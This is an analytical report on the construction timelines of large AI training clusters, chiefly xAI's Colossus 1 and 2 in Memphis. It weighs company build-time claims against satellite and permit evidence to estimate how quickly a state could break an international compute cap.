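# How fast large AI training clusters have been built since 2023, and what that implies for a state breaking a compute cap

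## What a training cluster is made of and what its build time measures

An AI training cluster is a large number of AI chips in one place, networked to work on a single training run, the long computation that produces a model. Since 2023, companies have built clusters of 100,000 chips or more. Some took well over a year, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly built its first, in Memphis, in 122 days.

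These build times matter outside the industry because several proposals for slowing AI development rely on a cap on computing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps). That is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025. A state that broke an agreed cap would need a cluster, and the time it took to assemble one would be part of the other states' warning time.

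Breakout is the usual term for a state training a model beyond the limit it agreed to, whether openly or in secret. Open breakout deserves as much attention as secret breakout. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the people behind a proposed coordinated slowdown, treats the breakdown of a deal and a covert project as separate risks and rates breakdown as the larger. In both cases, the state may have plenty of chips but no cluster to run them in. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, includes how long a state would need to build covert data centers among its open questions.

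Other states care about their response window, the time they have to act between detecting a breakout and its success. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower cheats at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it cheats two years in, it needs only 5.74 months, because both countries' stock of computing has kept growing during the pause. These numbers are illustrative, and the follower in the model starts with its computing already installed. A state that first had to build a cluster would also need the months of construction, and the other states would gain those months to respond if they noticed the work.

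*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses record build times to set how much notice a country should give before withdrawing from a treaty. It considers a state outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the compute limit and is starting to build the facilities. The notice period should leave signatories time to stay ahead of that state. The fastest build of a frontier data center so far took around four months, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build is scheduled to take twelve, so Finke recommends four months' notice. That recommendation depends on which two dates the "around four months" was measured between and how much of the cluster existed at the second one.

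### The parts of a cluster

The chips sit in racks, metal cabinets that also hold ordinary processors, memory and storage. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from the research organization Epoch AI, the rack now standard for Nvidia's chips holds 72 of them, stands a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times the power drawn by a common rack in a data center that does no AI work. A cluster of 100,000 chips fills roughly 1,400 of these racks.

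A network of cables and switches joins the chips inside each rack and the racks to one another. In training, the chips divide the work and exchange results at every step, so a fault in one part of the network can hold up all the other chips. Chips with power but no working network can still do small separate jobs, but not one large training run, which is one reason a site may count as finished weeks before anyone trains a large model there.

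A company can install a cluster in an existing building, which is called a retrofit build, or clear land and put up a new shell first, which is called a greenfield build. In either case the next step is the fit-out, when the company installs power distribution, cooling, racks and cabling inside the shell.

Cooling equipment takes up much of the site. Liquid flows through metal plates on the chips, picks up heat and passes it to water, which carries it out of the room. Chillers outdoors then remove the heat from the water. One type works with a tower in which water evaporates, and the other blows outside air over refrigerator coils. The racks use so much power in so little space that this equipment has to stand in the open, beside the building or on its roof. As a result, a large cluster is hard to hide, and its construction can be dated from overhead images.

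Electricity usually comes from the grid through a substation, which lowers the high voltage of the transmission lines to a level the site can use. A company that doesn't want to wait for a grid connection can install on-site power, mostly gas turbines and batteries, and many sites use both. Diesel generators provide backup if the main supply fails. Once all this is in place, engineers still have to test the power, cooling, chips and network until the cluster can run real work, a step called commissioning.

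Most of the cost of a training cluster is in the servers and network, while the construction work is in the facility and its utilities. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost of a typical site at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and network and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works. A state that already has its chips has therefore paid most of the cost, but it may not have started building.

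### Units of size and power

Chips differ too much in speed for a plain count to be useful, so Epoch AI measures sites in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the industry's standard chip in 2023 and 2024. To convert a site, Epoch AI adds up the peak speed of all its chips in 8-bit arithmetic, the format it believes most frontier training runs use, and divides by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The first cluster at Colossus 2, xAI's second site in Memphis, had about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts it as 278,000 H100-equivalents, about two and a half times the computing power of the same number of H100s.

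The unit measures peak arithmetic and leaves out the network. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them. Its total for a site is therefore best read as an upper limit on the size of the training cluster there.

Power can also be measured at several layers. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, and facility power adds cooling and losses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives 130 megawatts (MW) for the servers in a cluster of 100,000 H100s, based on the data sheet for Nvidia's server. The chips alone account for about 70 MW of that, using the ratio of 1.82 between server and chip power in Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Switches and management computers add a little more, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 139 MW of IT power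 for the first 100,000 chips in Memphis. Facility power would then be about 195 MW, at the ratio of 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes for most companies. For the largest cloud companies, including Google and Amazon, it assumes 1.2.

For the newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.53 to get server power, server power by 1.14 to get total IT power, and IT power by 1.4 to get facility power. The facility therefore draws 2.44 times as much power as its chips at full load. The average site draws 60–80% of its capacity over time, because machines stand idle or need maintenance.

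Companies do not always make clear which layer of power they mean. SpaceX, now the parent of xAI, said in its stock-market filing that the first cluster at Colossus 2 had "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". Epoch AI inferred from the number of chips that this must be server power, which corresponds to 239 MW of IT power. Whether a site counts as a gigawatt also depends on the layer. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, has eight buildings at 103 MW of IT power each, or 824 MW in total, but its facility power is nearly 1.2 gigawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building.

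### Start dates and end dates

Build time can run from when the company buys or leases the site, when work begins there, or when the first rack arrives. Counting from the purchase or lease can turn a build time of months into one of years. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industry, warns that more than four years can pass between buying land and delivering a data center.

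The end of the build can be defined in just as many ways. It could be any of four successive points: when the first chips get power, when part of the cluster begins a training job (first training), when all the chips in the stated size are running (the full-cluster date), or when a single run uses the whole cluster. The last two can be weeks apart, because training one model on 100,000 chips needs a more capable network than running many separate jobs on them.

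Here is an invented timetable for a retrofit with 100,000 H100s.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 10 | The company leases an empty factory |
| March 29 | First work on site |
| July 8 | The first rack arrives |
| July 22 | The first chips have power |
| July 29 | First training, on 10,000 chips |
| September 20 | Full-cluster date: all 100,000 chips are running |
| October 10 | First run that uses the whole cluster |

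A cluster's build time depends on which events mark its start and end. One build took three weeks from the first rack delivery to training a model, and four months from the first work on site to the same training job. It took nine months from January, when rent payments began, until all the chips were working on one model. Three possible starts and four possible ends give twelve durations for this build, the shortest being two weeks from first rack to first powered chips. Even the longest excludes the search for a site and the orders for long-lead equipment such as transformers and turbines, which must be placed many months before delivery.

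For a breakout, the relevant measure is assembly time, which runs from the decision to build to the start of the training run, assuming the state already has the chips. A state would need only three weeks if it had also prepared a site in advance, as the invented company had by July 8, when its building had power and cooling and was ready to receive racks. A state with chips in a warehouse and nothing else would be where the company was on January 10 or earlier.

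Which end date to use depends on the cap. By the draft treaty's estimate, 16 H100s need around a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that rate, the 10,000 chips in use on July 29 would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. Under a cap that strict, the date of first training is the one that matters, and a far smaller cluster would be enough to break the cap. Finke assumes a much higher limit, roughly what one American data center contributes to a current frontier run. A state trying to exceed that limit would want most of the cluster running, so the full-cluster date is the better guide. Finke adds that build times could shorten if a data center at the smallest scale the agreement restricts became easier to build.

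Public statements seldom make clear which of these dates they refer to. Epoch AI points out that some companies call a site "operational" once it draws power for its work, and others once a computing cluster first comes online. Companies have used three different terms for progress at the Abilene campus. Crusoe, the developer, announced on September 30, 2025 that the first phase, which consists of two buildings, was "live". A satellite image from four days earlier had shown trucks and construction equipment still at work around the second building. Oracle, which owns the chips and rents them to OpenAI, posted in April 2026 that 200 MW was "already operational", and in September told investors that 618 MW had been "delivered to the customer".

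Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* takes "delivered" to mean that the chips are installed and ready to use, because Oracle owns the chips and does not run the buildings. That seems the most likely reading, though a construction firm could use the same word for an empty hall with the power switched on.

### How Epoch AI dates a build

The main public source for the missing dates is Epoch AI's database of large AI data centers, which covers 99 sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced the database when it covered 13 sites, all in the United States. Epoch AI's analysts combine satellite images, permits and company statements with some drone footage. From above, they can tell an AI data center from a warehouse by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and substation. Air-quality permits list the number and size of generators and turbines, and building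 permits often give a planned completion date.

For its comparison of build times Epoch AI uses three milestones:

- **Construction kickoff** is the start of visible land clearing or construction, checked against images or local permits.
- **First operational** is the first sign of live electrical load or operation.
- **1 GW** is the earliest point at which total facility power reaches one gigawatt, which need not mean that the campus is complete.

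None of these dates marks when training took place. "First operational" is closest to the date the first chips were powered, and an outside observer can rarely see more than that.

The start of a greenfield build can be dated fairly precisely, because low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, clouds permitting, and show cleared land well. The start of a retrofit is harder to date, since crews can work inside an existing building for some time before anything changes outside. For Colossus 1, a retrofit, Epoch AI uses April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. If indoor work began earlier, the build took longer than that date implies.

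A "first operational" date often rests on an assumption. When nothing better is available, Epoch AI adds 150 days to the completion of the roof, the time it estimates fit-out, racks and network usually take. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, it defers the date until there is evidence of both. The rule is sensible for a database, but a site dated by the default will show five months between roof and operation even if its fit-out was exceptionally fast. Forecasts contain a similar allowance. For a second Stargate campus near Abilene, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* takes each building's completion date from a state filing and adds six months for commissioning and installation.

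Epoch AI's entry for Abilene rests on much better evidence. The analysts date the full operation of Building 1 to September 26, 2025. By then the shell and equipment looked complete, cars were parked outside, an existing substation could supply the load, and three months had passed since Oracle began delivering racks. They date Building 2 to December 24, the completion date in a state filing, which fits the images. The evidence for Buildings 3 and 4 is weaker. Both looked finished in March 2026, but Oracle's April post implied that only the first two buildings were running, so the analysts allowed another month and chose May 23. In support, they noted that this would put both buildings at about 16 months from land clearing to operation, the same as Building 1. They date the last two buildings to November 1, 2026, based on the seven months Building 3 took to go from a similar state to operation.

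These are careful guesses, but they use the pace of earlier buildings to date later ones. The campus's steady pace is therefore partly an assumption and can't serve as independent proof that builders keep to such a pace.

The size of a cluster at a given date is also an estimate. Where Epoch AI doesn't know the chips, it identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and fans, and uses a model to estimate how much heat they can remove, from which it calculates the IT power. A unit's actual capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how hard the operator runs the fans. In practice the errors have been smaller. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where the cooling capacity was known. At a Google site in Omaha, for example, it gave 210.5 MW for seven cooling towers, almost the same as the capacity implied by the flow rate in a permit.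 Its results were between 77% and 118% of other reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips. But Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those values, so they are a weak test of its accuracy at a new site. Epoch AI judges that, overall, its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause a larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* criticizes Epoch AI's published method for not explaining in detail how to analyze the images.

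An error in a site's estimated power also shifts the estimated date of the third milestone. If the estimate is one gigawatt and is off by a factor of 1.4, the true figure could be about 700 MW or 1.4 gigawatts. On a campus that opens two buildings every few months, that could move the crossing date by several months. Gaps between images and permits add to the error. Epoch AI warns that by the time an update first puts a site above one gigawatt, the site may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5. The kickoff date of a greenfield campus doesn't depend on the cooling model, so imprecision in the later dates should not cast doubt on it.

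Some sites have also gone undetected. Epoch AI estimates that on December 3, 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are American, and data centers below 100 MW are the most likely to be missing. The 10,000 H100s in the invented timetable, enough to break the draft treaty's cap in a little over a day, would draw about 14 MW, well below that threshold.

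## Colossus 1 in Memphis: a cluster installed in an existing factory

xAI installed its first large cluster, Colossus 1, in a vacant appliance factory in southwest Memphis. Elon Musk gave the build time as 122 days, without saying which day was the first. News reports, utility documents and satellite images supply most of the missing dates. They bear out a figure close to 122 days for the main stretch of construction. But xAI had the building for some weeks before that stretch began, and it was still replacing temporary equipment 17 months after it ended.

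### The factory and the lease

Electrolux stopped making appliances at the plant in June 2022. The first buyer withdrew when its finances changed, and Electrolux sold the building in late 2023 for $35 million, according to Evertiq's *Electrolux has completed the Memphis factory divestment*. The new owner, Phoenix Investors, renovates old factories and rents them out.

Phoenix was offering a well-equipped factory. Phoenix Investors' *Building is immediately available for lease* (2023) lists 785,000 square feet of air-conditioned space, heavy power feeds, a cooling tower, cranes and wastewater treatment, in a plant only ten years old. A 16-inch gas main and a 20-inch water main also served the site, according to a public update from MLGW (2025), the city's power, gas and water utility. The gas main mattered most, because xAI ran much of the cluster on gas turbines for its first months.

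xAI almost certainly started building work later than December 2023, the date given in *The Factory That Changed Everything*, a post in the newsletter Infrastructure Research. That date is six months before the public announcement. On December 27, Phoenix was still advertising for a tenant, and its managing director described the plant as ready for another manufacturer. The post appears to treat the sale to Phoenix as the start of xAI's project.

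NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer* reports that Musk looked for a vacant factory because he had been quoted 18 to 24 months for a new data center, which he thought would mean certain defeat. The earliest firm date for Memphis is March 10, 2024, when Musk held a video call with Ted Townsend, head of the Greater Memphis Chamber, the local business association, according to Surrett's *Behind the Musk deal*. Townsend told Forbes that xAI was in talks with seven or eight other sites before it chose Memphis.

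*Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers* (Ritter and Kirk, 2025) reports that xAI had leased the building by March, and xAI's *Why we chose Memphis* dates the company's arrival to the same month. Townsend said his staff had found solutions and lined up partners for xAI in less than three weeks. These accounts suggest that xAI signed in the second half of March. It would then have had the building for three to six weeks before April 24, when a new road appeared on the site, which Epoch AI takes as the start of construction.

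### The announcement and the approvals

The public learned of the project on June 5, 2024. The Greater Memphis Chamber wrote in its press release, *VELOCITY MEETS POTENCY* (2024), that the project still needed approval from the county's development agency and from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies Memphis. Epoch AI dates the start of construction to six weeks before the announcement.

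The mayor, the chamber and the utilities knew about the plan in advance, but city council members and community leaders told NPR (2024) that they heard of it the night before or the same day. At the press conference, Townsend declined to say where the supercomputer would be, citing "global security concerns".

Outsiders expected a much slower build. In May, the technology publication The Information reported that the supercomputer would be ready by August 2025. The Daily Memphian's *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall* (2024) then quoted a person familiar with the matter who expected it eight to twelve months sooner. Surrett and Hardiman (2024) reported on July 2, in *Memphis xAI to be complete in late July, early August*, that construction was half complete.

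### Nineteen days from first rack to training

Musk announced that the cluster had gone live at about 4:20 in the morning on July 22, 2024. In October, NVIDIA (2024) stated that 19 days had passed "from the time the first rack rolled onto the floor until training began". NVIDIA gave no calendar dates, but if training began on July 22, the first rack arrived on July 3. That fits well with the Memphis report from the day before that the build was half done.

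It is less certain that training began that day. Data Center Dynamics (2024) considered it unlikely, because engineers would first need time to find and fix faults. It also cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that xAI had only about 32,000 chips at the time. xAI did run into faults, including mismatched firmware, cable problems and occasional errors in the chips' transistors, according to R&D World's coverage of the launch of xAI's Grok 3 model. Still, a job on a few thousand chips could have started while crews worked on the rest. NVIDIA's statement would be true even if only that had happened, so the 19 days are best read as the time to first training on part of the cluster.

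xAI's 19 days cover only part of the project, though some retellings gave them as the total. TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang calls Tesla and SpaceX boss Elon Musk 'superhuman'* corrects that error and quotes the comparison behind it. Huang said that a supercomputer normally takes three years to plan and, once the equipment arrives, another year to get working. The 19 days correspond only to the early part of that last year.

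Before the first rack arrived, the hall needed power distribution and pipes for cooling water, with chillers outside, and the site needed a source of electricity. Supermicro and Dell each supplied about half of the racks. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on large computing systems, describes the Supermicro racks as units of eight servers and 64 chips, with a device at the bottom that circulates coolant. Crews therefore had to connect each rack to power, water and the network, but did not have to build it. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 1,560 such racks.

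xAI also needed the chips, at a time when every large technology company wanted them. It got a head start by taking chips that NVIDIA had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*.

By these dates, xAI spent 70 days preparing the building, counting from the appearance of the road to the arrival of the first rack, or 115 days counting from Musk's call with the chamber. Either way, the preparation took several times as long as the 19 days. A state with chips in a warehouse would also have to prepare a building for them.

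### Checking the 122 days

The better-known figure comes from Musk, who wrote on September 2, 2024, that the team had brought the 100,000-chip cluster online that weekend and that "from start to finish, it was done in 122 days". SpaceX (2026) repeated the claim in the prospectus for its stock-market listing and gave 91 and 64 days for later clusters at Colossus 2. It put the first Memphis cluster at about 130 MW of "compute power", which matches the server power of 100,000 H100s.

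Counting back 122 days from September 2 gives May 3. Epoch AI's start date of April 24 is only nine days earlier, which gives 131 days, and a company could fairly count from when the main work began and leave out a road. May 3 is the more likely start because Musk tied the 122-day figure to the September weekend. But the 122 days could also have run from March 22, about when xAI took the lease, to July 22, when Musk said the system went live.

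The end date is the weaker part of the claim. Epoch AI lists about 25,000 chips running on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2. If both figures are right, xAI brought about 75,000 chips into operation in 22 days. The second date also coincides with Musk's own post. The Information reported in September that Musk might be overstating how many chips were working as one cluster. In the last week of that month, people with knowledge of the project told Semafor that xAI had just run all 100,000 at the same time.

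Musk had written only that the cluster was "online", which could be true of racks that had power but were not yet working together. Semafor's sources are anonymous, but their account fits the doubts The Information had reported earlier that month. Late September is the safer date to use for the full cluster.

The table gives the number of days between the possible starts and ends. September 27 is the end of the week that Semafor described.

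| Counted from | To July 22: Musk says the system is live | To September 2: Musk says 100,000 chips are online | To September 27: all 100,000 run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 10: Musk's call with the chamber | 134 | 176 | 201 |
| April 24: new road on the site | 89 | 131 | 156 |
| May 3: start implied by Musk's figure | 80 | 122 | 147 |
| June 5: public announcement | 47 | 89 | 114 |

The row for March 10 comes closest to a breakout's assembly time, though it leaves out the time xAI spent looking for a site before the call.

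It is also unclear when a single training run first used the whole cluster. Lockwood mentions rumors that xAI did not design the four halls, each with 25,000 chips, to run as one system. But NVIDIA described one network with three tiers of switches and reported that xAI was training a very large Grok model on it. By February 2025, xAI was reporting jobs on more than 150,000 chips, which would be impossible if each hall worked alone.

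SpaceX compares its 122 days with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW greenfield data center. That comparison favors xAI because the Memphis site already had walls, a roof, road access, gas and water. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) goes further and describes the cluster as "erected from scratch", which is not true of the building.

### Power before the substation

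xAI began with almost no grid power. MLGW puts the supply from the old substation next to the factory at 8 MW. Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a blog post by a data center contractor, gives 15 MW for the factory's initial supply. The utility should know its own substation best, and its figure agrees with the 7 MW that Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated in July 2024. Patel reckoned that this would run about 4,000 chips, as Tom's Hardware reported. For the build time, the choice between 8 and 15 MW matters little, since xAI expected to draw up to 150 MW at peak.

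xAI made up the difference with gas generators. In July 2024, Tom's Hardware reported 14 mobile units at the site, which could supply 2.5 MW each, or 35 MW in total. Adding the 8 MW from the grid gives 43 MW. That would run 29,000 chips if the full cluster needs the 150 MW that xAI requested, or 22,000 if it needs the 195 MW implied by Epoch AI's usual ratio. Epoch AI's estimate of 25,000 chips on August 11 falls between these figures and matches the size of one hall. xAI most likely had enough power for one hall in midsummer and filled that hall first.

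MLGW planned to raise the old substation to 50 MW by August 1 for $760,000, the Memphis television station WREG reported. With the 14 generators, the site would then have had 85 MW, enough for 44,000 to 57,000 chips. To run all 100,000 at full load, xAI needed at least another 65 MW from its own turbines. It did bring in larger turbines, and Lockwood records at least one 16 MW unit. The number running on September 2 is unknown, but a shortage of power that weekend would explain why the chips did not all run together until later in the month.

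xAI used Tesla Megapacks, batteries the size of shipping containers, to keep this improvised supply steady. During training, thousands of chips start and stop their calculations together, so the cluster's power demand can jump faster than a turbine can respond. xAI later described a plan for more than 240 batteries that would let the site disconnect completely from the grid in emergencies or at times of peak demand. xAI's agreement with the utilities requires it to cut its use of grid power when demand is high.

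The permanent supply was to come from a new 150 MW substation, which xAI paid for. *The Factory That Changed Everything* reports that xAI built it in 97 days and finished in August 2024. No other source supports the 97 days, and several contradict the August date:

- In July 2024, Patel expected the substation to be ready only in the fourth quarter.
- The TVA's board did not approve the 150 MW until November 7, by the newsletter's own account.
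- In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the site was not yet fully online and that xAI was using temporary generators while MLGW worked to supply the first 150 MW.
- In a satellite image from March 6, 2025, Epoch AI's analysts saw the new substation "almost connected".

By May 5, 2025, MLGW was delivering the full 150 MW, 142 MW of it through the new substation. The connection therefore probably went live between early March and early May, six to eight months after Musk declared the cluster online. Contractors may have put up the substation's main structure in 97 days, but xAI could not yet draw power from it.

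The newsletter gives the same 97 days for a second new substation, meant to supply another 150 MW. That figure is too low if it covers the whole job, because MLGW described the substation as under construction on May 5, 2025, and Epoch AI could still see work in its yard on October 19, 167 days later.

xAI thus finished the cluster long before the grid was ready for it. With only the old substation, even at 50 MW, it could have run no more than about a third of the chips before spring 2025.

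### The dispute over the turbines

xAI ran turbines in Memphis before it had an air permit for them. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees energy, set out the critics' case in a letter to Musk. According to Pallone (2026), the company operated 35 turbines at Colossus 1 and has never explained under what authority. It applied for a permit on January 3, 2025, for only 15 of them, and six of those appeared to be running already. The Shelby County Health Department issued the permit on July 2.

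According to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*, environmental and civil rights groups challenged the turbines under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The strongest opposition came from the mostly Black neighborhoods nearby. Lockwood notes that the region's air had failed federal quality standards for three years in a row before 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the site, appealed the county's permit.

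xAI and its supporters answered that most of the turbines were temporary. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* promised that the remaining machines would serve only as backup once the second new substation was working. Tom's Hardware put the share to be removed in the first round at about half. xAI also argued that the 15 permitted turbines would make the site the lowest-emitting facility of its type in the United States. MLGW stayed out of the argument, saying it had no authority over generators on a customer's property.

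The promise has been only partly kept. Some turbines were removed when the first new substation came online, but in September 2025 Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues still counted about 240 MW of rented turbine capacity at Colossus 1, more than the 150 MW that MLGW had been supplying in May. xAI's claim about emissions covers the 15 permitted turbines, not the other 20 that Pallone asked about.

Opponents also objected to the grid connection. The Southern Environmental Law Center warned that such a large customer could make power less reliable for others and that ordinary households would subsidize xAI, partly through credits on its bills. Data Center Dynamics reported that xAI would spend $24 million on the first substation and then receive monthly rebates from the utility. xAI puts the cost at $35 million and says Memphis's utilities paid nothing.

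The county took 180 days to decide on the permit. If xAI had applied on April 24, 2024, and waited for a decision before running any turbines, a review of the same length would have ended on October 21, seven weeks after Musk declared the cluster online.

### Doubling the cluster

In his September post, Musk promised to double the cluster to 200,000 chips within a few months. xAI later said the doubling took 92 days. If those days are counted from September 2, the cluster would have had 200,000 chips in operation on December 3, 2024.

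Epoch AI estimates that the second 100,000 chips came online on February 17, 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000. The estimate relies on Musk's statements around that time, so the last chips may have been running earlier. But December 3, which is 92 days after the first 100,000, seems unlikely because Fortune reported in January that the site was not yet fully online. More likely, xAI counted its 92 days from a later start. NVIDIA wrote on October 28 that the doubling was already in progress, and 92 days from then would end on January 28, which fits both Fortune's report and Musk's announcement.

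xAI could reasonably measure the doubling from the day crews started on it. But another party that wants to know how soon 100,000 chips can become 200,000 should use the interval between the two states of the cluster, and the best estimate of that is about five and a half months. The second 100,000 therefore took about five weeks longer to arrive than the first had taken from the road to the September announcement, even though xAI already had the building and an experienced crew.

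Part of the expansion used a newer chip, the H200. Hetzner calls it roughly twice as powerful as the H100, but Epoch AI counts each as one H100-equivalent, because its unit measures peak arithmetic speed and the H200's advantage is in memory. The 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s therefore count as 200,000 H100-equivalents. Their IT power is 278 MW.

The next expansion was smaller than planned. In July 2024, Musk intended to add 300,000 NVIDIA B200 chips the following summer. Epoch AI counts 30,000 B200s at Colossus 1 by July 22, 2025, which raised the site to 276,000 H100-equivalents and 340 MW. By then xAI had begun work on Colossus 2.

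### Replacing the temporary cooling

xAI cooled the early cluster with air-cooled chillers. These machines come from the factory as complete units and use little water, so a builder can install them quickly. They also take up a lot of ground and consume more electricity than evaporative cooling towers. Water was available: MLGW's *xAi Project Quick Facts* allows the site up to a million gallons a day from the existing main. xAI has also planned an $80 million plant to supply it with recycled wastewater.

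In an image from September 17, 2025, during the cluster's second year, Epoch AI's analysts saw that xAI had removed some of the chillers and was adding large cooling towers. The second new substation looked finished but had no visible connection to the building. The analysts cut their estimate of the site's working capacity by about a quarter, from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents, and kept it there in October.

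Epoch AI estimates that full capacity returned on November 7, 2025. Its analysts inferred the earlier drop from the equipment they could see, and they chose the November date because xAI had expected the new substation to supply the building that fall. The grid may not have supplied the extra power that soon. *The Factory That Changed Everything* dates the TVA's approval of the second 150 MW to February 12, 2026. If that date is right, any recovery in November must have relied on the turbines.

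An image from February 11, 2026 is the first to show all the air-cooled chillers disconnected or gone. It also shows cables running from the new substation to the building. Three months later, SpaceX bought the factory from Phoenix for $185 million, as CoStar News (2026) reported. That month, the AI company Anthropic agreed to rent the entire cluster, which it described as more than 220,000 chips and over 300 MW. Anthropic's chip figure is close to Epoch AI's count of 230,000 and is the best outside check on the cluster's final size.

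## Colossus 2: how much faster the same builder was the second time

xAI started on its second Memphis site, Colossus 2, almost as soon as it had doubled the first. Epoch AI dates the doubling to February 17, 2025, and the first land clearing at Colossus 2 to February 28. SpaceX gives 91 days for the first cluster there, a quarter less than the 122 days it claims for Colossus 1. By Epoch AI's dates the new cluster took 233 days, against 131 for the old one.

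Most of the disagreement is about when the build began. The 91-day figure understates the time needed to build a cluster from an empty warehouse by more than three months.

### Two sets of dates

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a revised prospectus dated June 1, describes two finished clusters at Colossus 2 and a third that was not yet finished. The first cluster uses Nvidia's GB200 processors, and the other two use the GB300, which succeeded it. Epoch AI matched each cluster to the equipment visible in satellite images.

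| Cluster | Chips | IT power added | SpaceX's build time | Epoch AI's date | Days since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110,000 GB200 | 239 MW | 91 days | October 19, 2025 | 233, from land clearing |
| Second | 110,000 GB300 | 251 MW | 64 days | April 6, 2026 | 169 |
| Third | at least 220,000 GB300 | 456 MW | none given | June 15, 2026 | 70 |

SpaceX's own figures for the first two clusters, 210 MW and 220 MW, are lower because they are probably server power.

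The first cluster at Colossus 2 was much larger than the first at Colossus 1, which had 139 MW of IT power. xAI built both at almost the same rate, adding a little over 1 MW of IT power per day from the first visible work. Computing power grew faster at Colossus 2, by about 1,200 H100-equivalents per day compared with about 760 at Colossus 1, entirely because the chips were newer.

### When the 91 days began

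SpaceX does not say which event it counted the 91 and 64 days from, and it gives no start or end date for either figure where it reports them.

The 91 days can't have started when xAI bought the site. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that xAI bought the warehouse on March 7, 2025, and 91 days from then is June 6. But the earliest sign of racks in the building is a July post by Musk, and on September 8 Epoch AI's analysts could still see that crews had not fully connected the gas turbines. The purchase came a week after Epoch AI's date for the land clearing, so the seller may have let crews in early.

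Epoch AI's date could be late, since its analysts can only date what an image shows. The cluster probably came online after the September 8 image and no later than the October 19 one, which is 192 to 233 days after land clearing. The gap between images can therefore explain at most 41 of the 142 days between the two accounts.

Counting back 91 days from that range gives a start between June 9 and July 20. SpaceX most likely counted from the start of the main fit-out or the arrival of the first racks. By then xAI had been working on the site for 101 to 142 days.

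This also casts doubt on SpaceX's claim that it built the first cluster at Colossus 2 "even faster" than Colossus 1. Musk's 122 days for Colossus 1 probably began on May 3, 2024, two months before the first rack arrived. If the first racks reached Colossus 2 in July 2025 and the 91 days given for that cluster also began two months earlier, they would have ended in August at the latest, before the turbines were ready. The 122 days and the 91 days were therefore probably counted from different stages of the work.

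The 64 days for the second cluster are harder to date. SpaceX writes that this cluster followed the initial one, which suggests an interval between the two. If the 64 days began on October 19, they ended on December 22. But in an image from January 13, the new cooling equipment was still incomplete, and Epoch AI put the site's cooling capacity that month at about 350 MW, while both clusters together need about 490 MW. Cooling equipment can remove more heat in cold weather, so a December date isn't impossible, but xAI more likely had only part of the second cluster running by then. If all of it came online between the January and April images, the 64 days would have started between November 10 and February 1, when the work was again well under way.

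### What xAI repeated

xAI again began with an existing building. The warehouse has a million square feet of floor, more than the Electrolux factory, and came with two adjacent sites totaling 100 acres. Colossus 2 was therefore a retrofit build at first, with cleared land beside it for cooling, batteries and later buildings.

xAI was also familiar with the cooling equipment. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 119 air-cooled chillers on August 22, enough for about 200 MW, and Epoch AI counted 121 on September 8. xAI had therefore installed nearly all the cooling for the first cluster about eight weeks before the date Epoch AI gives for that cluster. From late autumn it added large arrays of dry coolers, which evaporate no water.

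xAI also rented much of its generating equipment again. Its main supplier, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, owned about 600 MW of gas turbines in September 2025, and about 400 MW of them were serving xAI's two sites. Solaris brought in further machines from other owners to deliver sooner. Renting let xAI avoid much of the wait for new turbines. For the longer term, Solaris and xAI set up a joint venture to own 900 MW, and Solaris expected to have over 1.1 gigawatts running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027.

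SpaceX credits its speed to experience and to doing much of the work itself. It has also had to pay extra for labor. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that an internal email offered employees a 20% pay premium for six-week assignments at its computing sites.

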